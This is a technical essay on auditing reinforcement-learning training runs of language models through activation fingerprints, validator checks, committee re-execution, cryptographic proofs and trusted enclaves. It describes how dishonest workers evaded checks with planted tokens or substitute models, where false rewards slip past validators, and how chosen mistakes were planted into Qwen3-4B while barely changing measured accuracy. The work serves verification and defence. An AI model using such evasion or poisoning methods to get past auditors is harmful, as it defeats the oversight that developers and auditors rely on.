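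That calculation probably makes both methods look better than they are, because backward passes seem harder to prove than forward ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that VeriLoRA's proof took 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step for a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. This ratio is hard to believe because it implies a 23-millisecond step, which would require about eight times the GPU's peak speed. If the GPU ran at 40 per cent of its peak, the step would take about 0.44 seconds, and the proof would take nearly 600 times as long.

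## What can be checked without a full proof?

Proving one GRPO step would take a GPU between a day and a week. An auditor can still learn a good deal from checks that need at most a few times as much computation as the training itself. These checks need less computation than a full proof because a trusted person or chip repeats some of the work, or because the developer makes a narrower claim.

### Fingerprints of a model's activations

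A developer who pays strangers to generate rollouts needs to know whether they ran the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a short fingerprint that a worker can attach to each response. To make it, the worker keeps the 128 largest values from the last layer's hidden states for every 32 tokens.

Large values are more stable than small ones, which rounding can turn into exact zeros on one GPU but not on another. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, 99.2 per cent of the 64 largest values kept the same exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) when the computation was repeated, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 values.

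To save space, the worker stores a polynomial that passes through the values. For two values, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the largest values are 7 at position 3 and 9 at position 10. Modulo 11, the line 5x + 3 passes through both points, so the worker stores only 5 and 3. A checker who runs the right model finds the largest values at the same positions and gets 7 and 9 from the line. If a different model had its largest value at position 6, the line would give 0 there, which almost certainly wouldn't match that model's value.

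A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states. To allow for rounding, the checker lets up to 38 of 128 exponents differ if the remaining digits are close. In tests on three models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and rejected no honest response.

The checker needs the model's weights and runs the model once over the finished text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put the GPU time for a similar check at about 1 per cent of that for generation, because a GPU is more efficient when it processes all the tokens together. The saving is probably smaller in reinforcement learning, where engines already generate many responses at once. VeriLLM also replaces TOPLOC's single trusted checker with randomly chosen ones. It assumes that most checkers are honest, and all need access to the model.

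### How INTELLECT-2 accepted rollouts from strangers

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used TOPLOC while training *INTELLECT-2*, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with GRPO. Volunteers' computers generated the rollouts, and trusted validator machines checked a random sample of the rollout files. Creating the TOPLOC fingerprints slowed generation by about 1 per cent. If a file failed the check, the system penalised and expelled the computer that submitted it.

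| What the validator checked | How | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Model | TOPLOC fingerprint | Any text that the worker ran through the right model |
| Sampling | The spread of the tokens' probabilities | A few planted tokens |
| Ending | Maximum length, or an end token with a probability above 0.1 | Extra attempts until a response ended early |
| Prompts | A seed computed from the worker's address, the step and its number of submissions | Several attempts at each prompt |
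| Reward | Whether the number lay within set bounds | A false reward within the bounds |

The seed determined which prompts a worker received, but not the random draws used to sample tokens, so a worker could generate several responses and choose which one to submit. Workers also ran the unit tests for coding problems, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe for the resulting rewards is the bounds check. A worker could have passed that check while reporting a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

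Nobody checked the training step, because the developer's own cluster performed it. The validators' checks protected the developer from its workers, but an auditor needs protection from the developer. An auditor could take over the validators' job but would need every version of the weights, each of which took up 62 GB in this run. Sending only the 16-bit weights that had changed would help. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that this reduced transfers more than a hundredfold in a live deployment.

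### Grail and the limits of fingerprints

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar network that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its fingerprint, called a sketch, takes 4 bytes per token. The worker assigns each of the 32 largest values of the hidden state to a numbered bucket, multiplies each bucket number by a random coefficient and adds the results. For example, three values in buckets 12, −9 and 14, with coefficients of 5, 20 and −3, give a sketch of 60 − 180 − 42 = −162. If rounding moved the first value into bucket 13, the sketch would be −157, which is within the tolerance.

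A validator with its own copy of the weights checks the sketches at 16 positions. Templar Research puts the chance of guessing one sketch at no more than 0.16 per cent, assuming all values are equally likely. But the sketches are sums of random terms, which cluster around zero, so guessing 0 every time would succeed at more than 1 per cent of positions, though guessing all 16 would still be practically impossible.

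Some dishonest workers generated text with a smaller model, then ran the right model over it to get valid sketches. Others changed the first few tokens of their responses to give away the answer, which made the responses much shorter because the model no longer had to work through the problem. Planted tokens are therefore a problem in practice, and fingerprints alone don't detect them.

The validators now also check the probability that the correct model assigns to the tokens, at the start of a response and over its whole length. Because this test sometimes flags honest responses, they penalise a worker only when many of its responses fail. A worker who planted tokens only occasionally could probably avoid a penalty. Grail's validators recompute the rewards, which closes one of INTELLECT-2's gaps.

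The trainer starts using rollouts before the validators have finished checking them, so a dishonest worker can influence about six minutes of training. The trainer also receives three to four times as many rollouts as it can use and keeps the groups it ranks highest. Templar Research publishes the code and live measurements, but describes no independent check of that selection or the model update.

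Neither TOPLOC nor grail hides the model from the checker. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reveals much less. The developer commits to the intermediate values of a response's computation and opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker than a full proof's. The method relies on differences between models that behave differently, so it isn't suited to finding a few planted tokens in text that the right model has processed.

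### Repeating parts of the training

Checking an update without a proof requires repeating it. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee does this. The client publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states. A public random number then selects some of the intervals, and each committee member repeats the training for those intervals from the saved states on its own GPU.

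Different GPUs give slightly different results, so the client first measures how much the results of honest runs differ. OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. The committee uses the same batch to compute one gradient at its own end state and another at the provider's, then checks whether the differences stay within three times the range measured in honest runs.

In the tests, OVIG rejected every interval in which the provider had skipped part of a batch, reused an old gradient, lowered the precision or altered the data. Su and colleagues also tried to push Qwen3-4B towards 100 chosen mistakes. The attack succeeded on 86 when unrestricted and on none when it had to stay within OVIG's limits.

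Checking 5 per cent of the run, in intervals of 2,000 steps, added 14.3 per cent to the computation. This was a small test that trained one 24.9-million-parameter matrix of Qwen3-4B. The overhead is also surprisingly low. Five committee members each repeat 5 per cent of the steps, which should add 25 per cent unless repeating a step is quicker than training it the first time.

At that rate, the committee checks 25 of 500 intervals, so a provider that falsifies one has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. To discourage this, the provider pays a deposit that it loses if caught. By OVIG's formula, a provider that stood to gain $100 million from one false interval would have to deposit about $2.1 billion.

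OVIG also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it reveals the model and the data to the committee. Its main tests don't include reinforcement learning. For a GRPO run, the developer would have to commit to the rollouts as the data for each step, and the client would have to measure again how much honest runs differ. Clipping might make these differences larger, because a rounding error can switch a token's gradient on or off.

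*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) requires only one honest provider. The client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee looks for the first difference. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each provider sends hashes of 20 evenly spaced states. The hashes match at step 3,200 but not at step 3,600, so the providers repeat those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes. This narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one. The providers then compare hashes for each operation within that step, and the referee recomputes only the first operation on which they differ.

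Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, but the two providers each have to do all the training and produce identical bits on different hardware. The software that ensures identical bits slowed training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60 per cent, so the two runs together would take about 3.2 times the GPU time of one ordinary run.

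If both providers cheat in the same way, the client accepts a false result. An honest second provider also needs the weights, the data and enough GPUs to repeat the run, and a leading AI company would be reluctant to give its weights and data to a competitor. In reinforcement learning, the second provider would also have to reproduce every rollout and reward.

### Proving a test result

Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs on a test, rather than how it was trained. In their system, zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical text, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adapt the weights to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score, without revealing the weights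 to the auditor.

The auditor can also measure how likely the model is to refuse certain requests, or compare the model's loss on two groups of texts. An unusually low loss on a single text can suggest that the model memorised it.

For a 512-token text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with one of 13 billion. Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate benchmarks on artificial numbers, not by timing complete proofs of real models, so the times cover only the operations they measured. The developer also has to commit to the model's weights once, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. With those models, proving 1,000 test texts separately would take 11 to 16 hours on one GPU.

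The length of the training run doesn't affect these times, but a model trained with a hidden reward could get the same score as one trained without it. Su and colleagues, for example, planted 10 chosen mistakes in Qwen3-4B during a run of 10,000 steps. The model learned all 10, but its overall accuracy changed by only 0.024 percentage points.

zkLLMPoT also scores texts that the auditor supplies, whereas rewards depend on what the model itself writes. To prove the average reward on a new set of problems, the developer would also need a proof of sampling.

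### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program. An auditor who knows the hash of the declared training program can then check whether that program produced the result.

The auditor has to trust the companies that made the chips. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, relies on Intel to attest the processor and on Nvidia to attest the GPU. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the encrypted link between the two adds less than 7 per cent to inference time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. A developer who trains in its own data centre has physical access to the chip, and the same paper warns that the design protects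 against hostile software but not against somebody with such access.

In reinforcement learning, the auditor would need attestations from the inference engine, the reward checker and the trainer, and a way to link their outputs. If only the trainer ran in an enclave, the developer could feed it any file of rollouts. The auditor would still need a list of abandoned runs.

Many existing GPUs can't run enclaves, and CPUs are too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore keeps the random numbers, the model and the optimiser in a CPU enclave and sends the gradient computation to an ordinary GPU. The enclave repeats a random sample of the GPU's work to check it.

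*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) moves the whole fine-tuning run outside the enclave. The provider sends the client hashes of intermediate states, and the enclave later repeats the parts the client wants to check. The weights stay with the provider, so the client never sees the model.

### Combining the checks for one run

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems with exact answers and wants to keep the weights secret. The developer could run the auditor's checking program in an enclave with a GPU and record the training as it happens. Liu and Sharma stream their training certificate directly to the checking party because of its size. If the developer streamed its commitments in the same way, it would also be unable to revise them later.

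The checking program would run the policy once over each finished response. If the developer had used a seeded sampler, the program could then repeat every random draw. This check would catch planted tokens much better than a test of the overall distribution would, but neither INTELLECT-2 nor grail describes it.

For example, if the program allows for rounding by accepting random numbers up to 0.001 beyond either end of a token's interval, a planted token with a probability of 0.001 passes about 0.3 per cent of the time, so five such tokens would almost never all pass.

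| Stage | Check | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | An auditor timestamps the commitments before a public beacon supplies the seed | Nobody can predict the beacon, and the auditor knows about abandoned runs | A biased set of prompts |
| Rollouts | The enclave runs the policy over every response and checks each draw | The enclave is secure | Draws near the edge of a token's interval |
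| Rewards | The enclave reruns the answer checker | The reference answers are right | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Updates | The enclave repeats a sample of the steps or all of them | The limits on rounding differences are well chosen | Changes within those limits, and any steps that it doesn't repeat |
| Final model | The developer proves a score with zkLLMPoT | The cryptography and its software are sound | Behaviour that the test texts don't bring out |

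The amount of computation seems manageable. In the earlier example of a GRPO step, generation took 70 per cent of the time and the update took 30 per cent, while a forward pass would take 10 per cent. Checking every rollout with a forward pass and repeating 5 per cent of the updates would add about 11.5 per cent to the original computation. Repeating every update would raise this to 40 per cent, compared with 32 times the original computation for a full proof. An auditor should probably ask for every update to be repeated, because the added computation is still modest and a 5 per cent sample would usually miss cheating that affects only a few steps.

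These figures assume that the enclave's GPU is as fast as the ones used for training and that the answer checker takes almost no time. They also leave out the test of the final model.

If the weights are public, the auditor can repeat the work on its own GPUs without an enclave. If they are secret, the main weakness is the developer's physical access to the enclave. The developer and the auditor could place the machine in a data centre that neither controls, but the developer would then have to trust the enclave to protect its weights from the data centre's operator.
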